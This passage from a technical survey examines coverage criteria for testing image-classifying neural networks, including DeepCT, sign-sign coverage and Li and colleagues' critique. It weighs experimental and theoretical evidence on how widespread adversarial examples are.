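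In the toy network, the input (0.1, 0) leaves the first neuron of the first hidden layer on and the second off. Suppose that the target is to have the first neuron off and the second on, which requires $4x_1+x_2\le 0$ and $-2x_2>0$. If neither input value may change by more than $d$, the smallest possible value of $4x_1+x_2$ is $4(0.1-d)-d=0.4-5d$, which reaches zero at $d=0.08$. The solver would return the input (0.02, −0.08), which lies on the boundary where the first neuron switches off.

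For a target in a deeper layer, Sun and colleagues' method takes the states of earlier neurons from an existing input. The solver searches only among inputs that share those states, so a failed search does not prove that the target is unreachable.

### Results on two digit classifiers

Ma and colleagues tested the procedure with $t=2$ on two small MNIST classifiers, each about 97.5% accurate on the test images. Network 1 has three hidden layers, of 64, 32 and 64 neurons. Network 2 has five, of 84, 42, 64, 42 and 84 neurons. They drew 1,000 seeds from the test images that the networks classified correctly.

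They began with random testing. For each seed, they made 10,000 copies and changed every pixel by a random amount of up to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. At least one copy fooled Network 1 for 194 seeds and Network 2 for 178 seeds, which makes 266 different seeds because 106 appeared in both groups. Ma and colleagues removed all 266 and sampled 50 of the remaining 734 for close study with DeepCT. Their results are averages over these 50 seeds, with coverage computed over all hidden layers:

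| Method | Sparse coverage | Dense coverage | Tests so far | Adversarial share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network 1** | | | | |
| Random testing | 2.28% | 34.95% | 10,000 | 0.00% |
| DeepCT, after layer 1 | 60.27% | 81.56% | 4,073 | 0.29% |
| DeepCT, after layer 2 | 76.94% | 91.98% | 6,768 | 2.17% |
| DeepCT, after layer 3 | 93.62% | 98.23% | 8,032 | 9.91% |
| **Network 2** | | | | |
| Random testing | 1.18% | 32.56% | 10,000 | 0.00% |
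| DeepCT, after layer 1 | 46.96% | 75.10% | 8,547 | 1.87% |
| DeepCT, after layer 2 | 68.91% | 87.52% | 11,573 | 3.53% |
| DeepCT, after layer 3 | 97.15% | 99.05% | 13,129 | 8.84% |
| DeepCT, after layer 4 | 97.41% | 99.11% | 13,217 | 9.35% |
| DeepCT, after layer 5 | 97.81% | 99.21% | 13,351 | 9.98% |

Random testing did worse than its dense coverage makes it look. Any single input puts every pair of neurons into one of its four configurations, which already gives 25% dense coverage, and 10,000 random copies raised this by only about ten percentage points on Network 1. The (0.5,2)-completeness on that network was 33.75%, which means that in about two thirds of the pairs neither neuron ever changed state.

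The main reason is probably that independent random changes largely cancel out when a neuron adds them up. For a first-layer neuron with 784 weights of equal size, random changes of up to 0.15 per pixel typically shift the sum by about a fiftieth of the largest shift possible within the same limit. The solver can use the weights to push every pixel in the direction that helps.

DeepCT reached high coverage, but it needed far more tests than combinatorial testing would need if neurons were switches that could be set freely. The seed leaves 6,048 pair configurations uncovered in the first layer of Network 1, and DeepCT made 4,073 tests while working on that layer, so each test covered at most about 1.5 new configurations on average. This is probably because the solver changes the seed as little as possible, so each new image differs from the seed in few neuron states besides the target.

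The adversarial shares don't allow a fair comparison between DeepCT and random testing, because Ma and colleagues kept only seeds for which random testing had found no adversarial examples. Random testing therefore scores 0.00%, though it had succeeded for 19.4% of the original 1,000 seeds on Network 1 and 17.8% on Network 2. Ma and colleagues explain that they removed the fragile seeds because random changes to them often produce many adversarial examples, which would have made the overall share look high. That precaution is sensible for measuring DeepCT's own share. Still, DeepCT found adversarial examples for all 50 seeds on both networks, so 10,000 random changes without a failure are weak evidence that an image is safe from attack.

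The cumulative adversarial share stays below 10%, but the share is much higher among the later tests. Multiplying the averages for Network 1 gives about 147 adversarial examples among the first 6,768 tests and about 796 among all 8,032, so roughly 650 of the 1,264 tests added for the third layer were adversarial, or about half. The same calculation for the third layer of Network 2 gives about 750 out of 1,556. Although these figures are rough, the overall share, which bears on whether most value combinations are adversarial, depends heavily on how many tests come from each layer.

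The share of adversarial examples among the generated tests also depends on the solver's objective. A cell contains every input that produces a given value combination, and the solver selects a point in it as close as possible to a correctly classified seed. This point is more likely to keep the seed's label than one further away, so the share among the tests does not estimate the adversarial share of the cells.

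Ma and colleagues suggest that combinations of a few neurons may be enough to expose many failures, as combinations of a few parameters are in ordinary software. But they tested only pairs ($t = 2$), so they could not compare the failures found with different values of $t$. They also worried that their solver would not cope with the number of neurons in practical networks. Ben Braiek and Khomh wrote in 2018 that DeepCT's effectiveness on large, complex networks "remains to be seen".

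### Sign-sign coverage

DeepCT records which neurons are on together but not how this affects the next layer. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), consider pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. They adapted their criteria from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which the avionics software standard DO-178C requires.

For a decision in a program that depends on several conditions, MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "(A or B) and C", a test with only C true gives "false", and a test with A and C true gives "true". The two tests differ only in A, so they show its effect. Two more tests, one with B and C true and one with only B true, do the same for B and C. These four tests are enough, although the three conditions have eight combinations of values.

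In a network, Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. The sign of a neuron is positive if its sum $u$, before the activation function, is zero or more, and negative otherwise. Two inputs give *sign-sign coverage* of a condition neuron $i$ and a decision neuron $j$ if three things hold:

- The sign of $i$ differs between the two inputs.
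- Every other neuron in the same layer as $i$ keeps its sign.
- The sign of $j$ differs between the two inputs.

The score is the share of such neuron pairs for which the test set contains two suitable inputs. Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage with a threshold of zero, because every decision neuron must be positive for one of the two inputs. The only exception is when a neuron's sum is exactly zero.

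Sun and colleagues give an example from the toy network. For the input (0.1, 0), the sums in the first hidden layer are 0.4, 0 and −0.1. For (0, −1), they are −1, 2 and −1. Zero counts as positive, so only the first neuron changes sign. In the next layer, the first neuron's sum goes from 0.8 to −14, so the two inputs cover this pair of neurons.

Covering a pair does not prove that the condition neuron changed the decision by itself, which is what MC/DC is meant to show for a condition in a program. The criterion keeps the signs of the other neurons fixed, but not their values. In the example, the decision neuron computes $2a-7b+c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the outputs of the first hidden layer. If $a$ alone dropped from 0.4 to 0, the sum would be exactly 0, which still counts as positive. The sign changes only because $b$ rises from 0 to 2.

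Three companion criteria also count large changes in value, and the tester decides what is large. *Value-sign coverage* requires the condition neuron to change in value while every neuron in its layer keeps its sign, and the decision neuron in the next layer to change sign. *Sign-value coverage* requires the condition neuron to be the only one in its layer that changes sign, and the decision neuron to change substantially in value but keep its sign. *Value-value coverage* requires both neurons to change in value while the decision neuron and every neuron in the condition layer keep their signs.

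### The cost of sign-sign coverage and what raises it

Two adjacent layers with $s_k$ and $s_{k+1}$ neurons have $s_k\times s_{k+1}$ neuron pairs. One of Sun and colleagues' ten MNIST classifiers has five hidden layers, of 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons, and ten output neurons, so it has 23,602 pairs, not counting those that include input pixels. Each linear program for this network took between 0.49 and 0.94 seconds on a laptop, depending on the layer. If one program per pair were always enough, covering the whole network would take nearly five hours. Two layers of 4,096 neurons each would have 16.8 million pairs. At half a second per pair, the search would take about 97 days, not counting the extra time needed to solve larger programs.

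Sun and colleagues propose a shortcut: testing each decision neuron with only the ten condition neurons that have the largest weights by absolute value. This would leave 3,120 pairs in the same network. They found coverage and adversarial shares comparable to those for the full list on all ten classifiers.

Scoring an existing test set doesn't require a solver, and Usman and colleagues included all four criteria in DNNCov, a tool that only measures coverage. But scoring can be slow, because any two tests may cover a neuron pair together, and 10,000 tests form about 50 million pairs. Chen and colleagues left the criteria out of their main study because collecting the scores took too long for large datasets and models.

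Using the linear programs, Sun and colleagues reached 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage on the ten MNIST classifiers, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial. On a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, they replaced the solver with a search that follows the network's gradient. They reached more than 90% coverage, but an average of 84.36% of the tests were adversarial. The network and the data also differ, but the search method is a plausible cause of much of the gap, because the gradient search starts from an image made with FGSM, a standard attack, whereas the solver looks for the smallest change that meets the criterion. A high adversarial share may therefore depend more on how the tester generated the inputs than on the criterion.

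Natural images cover far fewer pairs. Sun and colleagues measured the coverage of MNIST test images, first with only the zeros, then with zeros and ones, and so on up to all ten digits. Neuron coverage was above 90% with the zeros alone. Sign-sign coverage rose roughly in line with the number of digits and did not exceed about a third on any of the ten networks. They conclude that sign-sign coverage can measure how many test inputs are meaningfully different. However, the number of images also grew about tenfold, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Ordinary images are likely to score low because sign-sign coverage requires two inputs that differ in the sign of only one neuron in a layer, and two scans of different digits will usually differ in the signs of many.

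### Longer paths and selected neurons

Some later criteria extend the combinations across more layers. Guo and colleagues describe DeepPath, a 2019 family of criteria that lists sequences of on/off states along chains of neurons in successive layers. Three layers of 64 neurons contain 262,144 chains with one neuron from each layer. Each chain has eight possible sequences, for a total of about 2.1 million.

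*Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* limits the number of neurons instead. Its criterion selects the neurons in a layer that matter most to the network's decisions and groups each one's outputs on the training data into clusters. It then counts the combinations of clusters that the tests produce across all the selected neurons at once. Each neuron can have more than two states, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of neurons selected. Ten neurons with three clusters each have 59,049 combinations. Each image produces only one, so a test set of 10,000 images could cover at most 17%.

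## The argument of Li and colleagues, premise by premise

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that structural criteria divide the inputs so finely that coverage becomes a poor guide to failures. For example, a layer of 64 neurons has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible on/off states, but the MNIST dataset contains only 70,000 images. Their four-page paper appeared in the new-ideas track of ICSE, a major software engineering conference, and they call the work a "preliminary exploration".

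In the abstract, Li and colleagues claim that adversarial examples occur throughout the space that the criteria divide up, whereas the available natural samples are very sparse in it. They infer that the failures earlier researchers found with high-coverage tests were "more likely due to the adversary-oriented search" than to the coverage. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, quote another finding from Li and colleagues' paper, that in initial experiments with natural inputs, a test set's coverage did not correlate with how many of its inputs the network misclassified.

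### What a cell has to be like for coverage to help

In a longer paper from the same group, *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019), Li, Cao and colleagues attribute the usefulness of code coverage to two properties. The first is homogeneity, which means that the inputs covering the same part of a program either all cause an error or all avoid it, so testers can save effort by not testing that part repeatedly. The "not over 20" group in the postage example is nearly homogeneous, because the mistake affects only parcels of exactly 20 kilograms. The second is diversity, which means that reaching high coverage requires tests that run unusual parts of the program, where there may be rare errors.

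Homogeneity is a matter of degree, and the longer paper uses a standard formula that measures it. Let $H$ be 1 if the network classifies a randomly chosen input correctly and 0 if it does not, and let $Z$ be the cell that the input falls in. The law of total variance splits the variation in $H$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(H)=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(H\mid Z)]+\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[H\mid Z])$$

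The first term is the average variation within cells, and the second is the variation in accuracy from cell to cell. Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 images right, so $\mathrm{Var}(H)=0.9\times0.1=0.09$. Suppose also that 800 of the images fall in one cell and 200 in another. If all 100 errors are in the smaller cell, the variation within cells is $0.2\times0.25=0.05$. A tester who samples each cell in proportion to its size then needs five ninths as many labelled images to estimate the accuracy equally well. If 10% of the images in each cell are errors, the variation within cells is still 0.09, and knowing the cells doesn't help.

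Giving each image its own cell would make every cell perfectly homogeneous, but sampling every cell would then mean labelling all 1,000 images. Li and colleagues recognise this conflict in the longer paper, where they say that a division has to be finer to account for errors more precisely, and that a finer division is harder to represent with a small sample. They apply the formula to estimating accuracy and acknowledge that testers mainly use structural coverage to find failures. The conflict exists for both purposes, because one test can represent the other inputs in its cell only if there are other inputs and they give the same result.

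The branches a programmer writes often provide homogeneity because the same instructions process every input that takes a branch. Li and colleagues see no equally obvious structure in a network. They also argue that a network offers only probabilistic guarantees, so some wrong predictions are expected, in a small share of cases, and a single failing input is "hardly helpful" for debugging it. This argument is partly a judgement about which failures matter. A hospital that wants to know how often a classifier will misread patients' scans may accept it, but someone defending a system against attackers probably will not.

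### How sparse natural inputs are

Whether natural inputs are sparse depends on what the criterion counts. DeepGauge's multisection coverage, with 10,000 sections for each of LeNet-4's 148 neurons, counts 1.48 million sections. Each image can reach up to 148 of them, and the 10,000 MNIST test images reached 39.7% in Ma and colleagues' experiment, so natural inputs are not especially sparse by this count. If a criterion instead counts value combinations, each fixing the section of every neuron, there are $10{,}000^{148}$, or $10^{592}$, and the test images can reach at most 10,000 of them.

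Sparsity is therefore a serious problem for criteria that count large value combinations, such as top-k neuron patterns, where almost every ImageNet photograph produced its own pattern. It is a smaller problem for DeepCT with pairs of neurons, because each pair has only four configurations, and for criteria that treat neurons one at a time. The objection can still apply to single-neuron criteria in a different way. Many natural images may fall in the same section of one neuron's range, but they can differ in every other neuron, so there is little reason to expect the network to handle them all correctly or all incorrectly.

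The abstract refers to "available" natural samples, which leaves open whether a cell is empty because nobody has collected the right photograph yet or because no photograph could produce that combination. A coverage score counts both cases as gaps in the test set. Li and colleagues note in the longer paper that structural coverage in effect assumes all cells are equally probable, so a tester gets as much credit for reaching a cell that never occurs in use as for reaching a common one.

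### Two ways for adversarial examples to be everywhere

In the longer paper, Li and colleagues conclude that the wide distribution of adversarial examples breaks the logic of homogeneity and diversity. Their conclusion follows if most cells contain both adversarial examples and inputs that the network classifies correctly. A passing test in such a cell is weak evidence about the other inputs there, and a tester can cover every cell without finding a failure.

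But adversarial examples could also be widespread because many cells contain almost nothing else. Those cells would be close to homogeneous, and a tester who covered a new one would usually find a failure. Coverage would still be a poor guide, because if nearly any new cell yields a failure, the score would not help the tester choose between them. Cody and colleagues attribute to Li and colleagues the similar claim that adversarial examples make up the vast majority of the universal set, the set of all value combinations that a criterion's division allows. That claim is stronger than the abstract's, and the argument from broken homogeneity depends on mixed cells instead.

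### Too coarse and too fine

In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) summarise the 2019 paper as objecting that the criteria may divide inputs too coarsely to pick out adversarial examples, yet too finely to help with natural inputs that the network gets wrong. They attribute this partly to how adversarial examples are distributed in the data and partly to the rarity of natural failures.

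A hypothetical layer with two neurons, $p$ and $q$, shows how a division can be too coarse. Each neuron has a training range from 0 to 10, which the tester divides into ten equal sections. The network labels an image 9 if $q$ is at least twice $p$, and 4 otherwise. A scan of a 9 produces $p=3.2$ and $q=7.6$, and the network labels it correctly. A slight alteration to the pixels changes the outputs to 3.8 and 7.2, and the label to 4. Both images fall in the fourth section of $p$ and the eighth section of $q$, so they share a cell even if the tester counts combinations of the two neurons. If the original is already in the test set, adding the adversarial example does not raise the coverage score.

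Narrower sections would separate these two images, but no division of these two neurons' outputs can separate images that produce identical values. A genuine 4 and another altered 9 might both produce $p=5.5$ and $q=7.5$. The network labels both images 4, which is right for the first and wrong for the second. Whether a prediction is correct depends on the image's true label, which the cells do not record.

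Suppose the layer has 20 neurons and the tester records only whether each is on or off. This gives $2^{20}$, or about 1.05 million, cells. If the network misclassifies 200 of 10,000 natural images, there are more than 5,000 cells for every failure. If the images were spread evenly, about 99% of them would be alone in their cells. Real images cluster more than that, but a tester who finds a failure may still have no other natural image in the same cell to suspect. And unless failures gather in particular regions, an image that reaches a new cell has the same 2% chance of failing as any other.

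These two problems need opposite remedies. Merging cells until each contained many natural images might reveal groups of natural failures, but it would mix adversarial examples with correctly classified images even more. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, addressed only coarseness. They observed that corner-case behaviour remains to be found after neuron coverage has reached 100%, and called for a better criterion. If the dilemma is real, a finer criterion may catch more adversarial examples, but the tester will learn less from it about natural failures.

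Both sides of the dilemma rest on facts that vary between networks or attacks. Misclassified natural inputs are rare for a good digit classifier but common for the ImageNet networks in Li and colleagues' longer paper, where VGG-19 classified 72.7% of the test photographs correctly and ResNet-50 classified 75.9% correctly. Attacks also differ in how far they move neurons into new cells. The charge that the criteria are too coarse fits CW better than FGSM, because CW sometimes left strong activation coverage unchanged.

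Li and colleagues write, in a sentence that Cody and colleagues quote, that their observation "intuitively contradicts" the effectiveness of structural coverage. The inference is intuitive but not conclusive. Mixed cells would make coverage a poor guide to adversarial examples, and sparse, scattered failures would make it a poor guide to failures on natural inputs, but neither premise rules out a useful correlation. Coverage could still help a tester if errors were even slightly more common in rarely visited cells, which can only be determined by measurement.

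### Did coverage find the earlier failures?

The claim about adversary-oriented search is meant to explain earlier reports that high-coverage testing exposed many failures. Li and colleagues suspected that the search method, rather than the coverage, was responsible. If adversarial examples exist near almost every image, a search that makes small, well-aimed changes will find some regardless of its coverage target. This argument doesn't require sparse natural inputs or mixed cells.

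It fits DeepGauge well. Ma and colleagues made their adversarial examples with four standard attacks and measured coverage afterwards, so they did not use coverage to find them. DeepXplore searches for inputs that both activate new neurons and make the networks disagree, and the second objective could account for most of the failures by itself.

DeepCT fits less well, because its solver's objective does not favour wrong labels, yet it found adversarial examples for all 50 seed images. One could still call its search adversary-oriented in a loose sense, since it uses the network's weights to make small changes to correctly classified images. But then it is hard to tell how much of its success came from the coverage targets and how much from using the weights.

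To separate the effect of the coverage target from that of the search itself, a researcher would have to run the same search with and without the target, on the same budget. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report that Li and colleagues saw no advantage or gain in information from using coverage metrics to generate adversarial examples, compared with conventional attacks such as FGSM. Li and colleagues are more cautious in their abstract, where they write "more likely", and that wording fits an inference from how common adversarial examples are. Later researchers made the direct comparison.

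### The experiments with natural inputs

The lack of correlation between coverage and misclassified inputs is an observation, so it does not depend on the premises. It would hold even if adversarial examples occupied only a few cells. Sparse natural inputs and scattered failures could explain it, but so could a criterion that measures something unrelated to errors, or an experiment too small to detect a real relationship.

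The last possibility is hard to exclude. Cody and colleagues list the 2019 paper among those that used MNIST, but neither its abstract nor their account of it includes the test set sizes or the correlation coefficients. Failures on MNIST are so rare that their counts depend mostly on chance. The LeNet-5 in Li and colleagues' longer paper was 98.7% accurate, so a random set of 100 test images would contain 1.3 failures on average, and about 27% of such sets would contain none.

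Suppose that test sets with high coverage averaged 1.6 failures and an equal number of sets with low coverage averaged 1.0. The correlation between coverage and failures would be only about 0.25. A researcher would need roughly 120 test sets for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A null result from a few dozen sets would therefore be compatible with a difference that a tester would care about.

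Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, report that the 2019 paper and one other found no significant correlation between coverage and failures on natural test sets, but that a positive correlation appeared when adversarial inputs were present. This contrast supports Li and colleagues' suspicion about earlier results. If a researcher mixes strong adversarial examples into some test sets, those sets will contain more failures, and they may also score higher on coverage because the attack has disturbed the neurons. Coverage and failures then rise together even if coverage is useless for finding natural failures.

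The experiments also counted misclassified inputs rather than faults, a practice that Aghababaeyan and colleagues consider misleading. One test set might contain ten misclassified inputs with a single cause, while another contains only four, each with its own cause. The second set exposes more faults. If coverage increases with variety, it could be higher for the second set, but a correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs would not show that benefit.

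## Are most value combinations adversarial?

Cody and colleagues took the objection to mean that adversarial examples make up the vast majority of the universal set, but Li and colleagues write in their abstract only that such examples are "pervasively distributed". There is good evidence that adversarial examples are widespread, but it does not follow that they are the vast majority, and for some criteria they are not.

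### Widespread does not mean most

Adversarial examples can be widespread even if they make up a small fraction of the inputs. Suppose a criterion divides the inputs into 1,000 cells, and each cell contains one adversarial example and 999 inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial examples then make up only 0.1% of the inputs, even though every cell contains one.

The majority claim also conflates value combinations with inputs. The universal set consists of value combinations, but only an input can be adversarial, because the term describes how an input relates to an original image and its correct label. To call a combination adversarial, one has to decide how many of the inputs in its cell must be adversarial. In the example, all 1,000 cells are adversarial if one such input is enough, but none are if most of the inputs in a cell must be adversarial.

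Cody and colleagues do not specify which they mean, and their introduction uses the milder word "abundant". Aghababaeyan and colleagues keep the abstract's wording for adversarial inputs, but they describe only misclassified natural inputs as sparse. Cody and colleagues concede that the criticism may be true of DeepGauge and DeepCT, but they do not test it. They base their reply on a measure that does not use the universal set.

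### Combinations that no input can produce

Suppose one ReLU neuron computes $\max(0,x)$ and another computes $\max(0,-x)$. Only the first is on when $x$ is positive, only the second is on when $x$ is negative, and both are off when $x$ is zero. Dividing each neuron's values into on and off gives four combinations, but no input, adversarial or natural, can produce (on, on).

Such gaps multiply when a criterion combines many neurons. A layer of 64 neurons in 32 mirrored pairs like this one, each with its own $x$, has $4^{32}$ on/off states. Inputs can produce at most $3^{32}$ of these, or about one in 10,000. If we exclude the states that require some $x$ to be exactly zero, the fraction falls to at most one in 4.3 billion.

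Neurons in successive layers constrain each other even more tightly. Suppose that neurons $p$ and $q$ have training ranges from 0 to 10, and that a neuron $r$ in the next layer adds their outputs and has a range from 0 to 20. The tester divides each range into 1,000 sections. Once $p$ and $q$ are each in a particular section, their sum can vary by only 0.02, the width of one section of $r$, so the output of $r$ must fall in one of at most two sections. Inputs can therefore produce at most two million of the three neurons' billion combinations of sections.

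A neuron that adds up many outputs can fall in more sections, but still only a few. If, for illustration, its training range is a tenth of the widest range its inputs could give it, fixing the sections of the previous layer leaves at most 11 of its 1,000 sections possible. For a layer of 84 such neurons, inputs could produce fewer than one in $10^{164}$ of the joint combinations. Every fully connected layer has a constraint of this kind. If a criterion fixes the section of every neuron in several such layers, nearly all the combinations in its universal set are probably impossible, in which case the majority claim is false.

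Cody and colleagues' formal definition restricts the universal set to "valid" value combinations. If this excludes combinations the network cannot produce, the empty cells no longer count against the claim that most combinations are adversarial. But a tester cannot tell from the intervals alone which combinations the network can produce, and would have to search for them.

Impossible combinations matter much less for small groups of neurons. In the DeepCT experiment, Ma and colleagues altered a single seed image and produced, on average, 98.2% of one network's pair configurations and 99.2% of the other's, so at most 1.8% and 0.8% can be impossible. For a single neuron, every section between its training minimum and maximum is possible. If the training image that gave the neuron's lowest output is gradually faded into the one that gave its highest, the output changes continuously and so passes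 through every section between them.

### Combinations that only unnatural inputs produce

An image halfway through a fade from a 3 to an 8 looks like a double exposure and, like random noise, may have no correct label. Such inputs can reach cells that no natural image reaches, but they are not adversarial examples. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) also distinguishes white noise from adversarial examples.

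Noise makes up almost all of the space of possible images. In the DeepCT experiment, an altered image could differ from the original scan by up to 0.15 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The images within that distance of a 784-pixel scan fill at most $0.3^{784}$ of the pixel space, or about one part in $10^{410}$. Adversarial examples of this kind could fill the space only if there were at least $10^{410}$ scans to alter.

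This calculation gives the share of images, and the share of cells could be quite different. Random pixel values largely cancel out when a neuron adds them up, so many noise images may fall in the same few cells. Still, the absence of natural images from a cell doesn't show that it contains adversarial ones. The cell may be impossible to reach, or it may contain only noise, double exposures and other images without a correct label.

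Natural images and adversarial examples can also share a cell, like the scan of a 9 and its altered copy in the previous section's two-neuron example. The same cell may contain misclassified natural inputs and altered copies that the network still classifies correctly. These correctly classified copies are easy to overlook because they are neither natural nor adversarial.

### Counting sections and counting combinations

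Natural images reach a large share of the single-neuron sections but almost none of the joint combinations, as the LeNet-4 count in the previous section showed. A joint combination specifies one section for every neuron. LeNet-5 has 268 neurons, so 1,000 sections per neuron give 268,000 single-neuron sections but $10^{804}$ joint combinations.

For single-neuron sections, then, natural inputs are not a tiny minority. In the DeepGauge experiment, Ma and colleagues doubled LeNet-5's test set by adding adversarial examples, and the share of sections covered rose from 68.5% to between 71.2% and 73.8%, depending on the attack. Even for the attack that added the most sections, natural images alone covered 93% of the total. Some of the remaining 7% might also contain natural images outside the test set. Most sections may well contain adversarial examples too, but few of those covered in this experiment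 can have contained only adversarial examples.

Natural images fill only a small share of the joint combinations, even when impossible combinations are excluded. As one digit fades into another, the image reaches a new joint combination whenever any of the 268 neurons crosses into a new section. The 10,000 test images form about 50 million pairs, each with its own fade. Inputs can therefore reach far more joint combinations than there are test images, but most of the images in these fades are not natural.

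Collecting more photographs would not necessarily fill the gaps. If all natural images of digits lay on a flat ten-dimensional sheet in the pixel space, the 64 neurons of a first hidden layer could cut this sheet into at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{10}\binom{64}{i}\approx 1.8\times10^{11}$$

pieces, each with its own on/off state. That is one in 100 million of the layer's $2^{64}$ states, so natural images could never reach the rest. A real set of images is curved and can pass through more states than a flat sheet can, but the example shows how cells can stay empty of natural images for reasons other than a shortage of data.

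Li and colleagues had the same problem in their longer paper on estimating a network's accuracy. They divided the output range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into 20 sections and wanted to choose a small sample of images that represented the joint cells. A layer of 84 neurons has about $10^{109}$ such cells, and the collected images were too sparse for the calculation. They therefore treated the neurons as independent and matched the sample to the full dataset one neuron at a time. In most of their experiments, this method needed only about half as many labelled images as random sampling to reach the same precision. Single-neuron sections can evidently carry useful information about accuracy on natural inputs even when nearly all joint cells are empty.

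### How close adversarial examples are

Mathematical results support the claim that adversarial examples are widespread, but only under certain conditions. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, treat images as points in a cube, with one dimension per pixel and pixel values from 0 to 1. They consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let $M$ be the highest density that the natural images of this class reach anywhere, relative to images distributed evenly over the whole cube. They prove that a random image of the class is either misclassified already or within a Euclidean distance $b$ of an image with a different predicted label, with probability at least

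$$1-M\,\frac{e^{-2\pi b^2}}{2\pi b}$$

If the images were distributed evenly, $M$ would be 1, and the probability would be at least 99.97% for $b=1$, which is a short distance for a 784-pixel image because opposite corners of the cube are 28 apart. But natural images are far more concentrated. If a class of digits filled only $10^{-100}$ of the cube, $M$ would be at least $10^{100}$, and the formula would guarantee nothing for distances below about 6. Changing every pixel by 0.15, the limit in the DeepCT experiment, moves an image by only 4.2. The result is also less relevant at larger distances, because the proof's definition counts a change that turns a 4 into a genuine 9 as adversarial.

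Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images, and that highly concentrated datasets may be relatively safe. In their experiments, classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to fool than classifiers of MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although both kinds of image contain about the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136). They attribute at least part of the difference to MNIST's greater concentration. Much of the research on coverage uses MNIST, where this theoretical case for widespread adversarial examples is weaker than for photographs.

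Errors can be close to almost every input and still be extremely rare. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* with an artificial task in 500 dimensions. They trained a network on 50 million points to classify whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Gilmer and colleagues then started from random points on the inner sphere and searched along its surface for errors. The errors they found were an average of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The search never left the sphere, so the correct label was certain.

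They also prove a limit on how far away errors can be on average. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the greatest possible average distance to the nearest error is about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point one chooses as the pole. Even if all the errors form a single cap around the pole, the cap has to extend almost to the equator to contain 1% of the surface, and so it comes close to most points.

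Nearby errors are avoidable in this task. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network on an unlimited supply of points, and it made no errors. They also searched for errors in the original kind of network and found none in fewer than 100 dimensions.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) later found a similar contrast on photographs in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, such as aeroplanes and cats. Small adversarial changes could fool the networks on most of the images. For each image where an attack succeeded, the researchers tried 2,000 random changes at each of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the size of that attack. Even the largest random changes usually caused no error, although they made the aeroplane in one example hard to make out.

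Sutton and colleagues explain this with a model of two classes, each filling a ball of radius 1. If the centres are 0.1 apart, the best classifier is a flat boundary halfway between them. In two or three dimensions, such balls would overlap almost completely, but in 10,000 dimensions they share less than a hundred-thousandth of their volume. With points distributed evenly in each ball, the formulas in the paper give the following results for 10,000 dimensions:

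- The classifier is right for more than 99.999% of points.
- More than 99.999% of points have an adversarial change of length 0.1 or less.
- At most about 3 in 100,000 random changes of up to that length lead to an error.

A typical point is about 0.05 from the boundary, so an attacker who moves it 0.1 straight towards the boundary will get it across. A random change of length 0.1 is spread over 10,000 directions and typically moves the point only about 0.001 towards or away from the boundary.

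The random tests in the DeepCT experiment are consistent with this. If 10,000 random changes to a seed produced no adversarial example, such examples probably make up less than about 0.03% of the altered images within the permitted distance. Yet the solver found adversarial examples for all 50 such seeds that Ma and colleagues gave it.

But a small share of the images near a seed could still occupy a large share of the cells. Most of the pair configurations that the solver reached take up so little of the space around a seed that 10,000 random changes missed them. Random testing therefore gives no information about what those cells contain. About 10% of the solver's own tests were adversarial, but this is only weak evidence, because the solver kept its tests as close as possible to correctly classified seeds.

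### The strongest claim that survives

For criteria that combine many neurons, the natural images a tester has collected occupy a negligible share of the cells that inputs can reach. Most of these images have an adversarial example nearby, usually in a different cell, at least in networks not trained to resist attacks. On LeNet-5, for instance, 10,000 adversarial examples made with FGSM added 9,677 new top-3 patterns to those from the original test images. An attacker can make many adversarial examples from one natural image, so the cells known to contain adversarial examples can easily outnumber those known to contain natural images.

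This supports Li and colleagues' suspicion about earlier test searches, because a search that alters natural images can find failures as long as they are close to those images. But it does not show that an uncovered combination probably contains a failure. A tester can make harmless altered copies at least as easily as adversarial ones, and Sutton and colleagues' results suggest that random changes produce harmless copies far more often.

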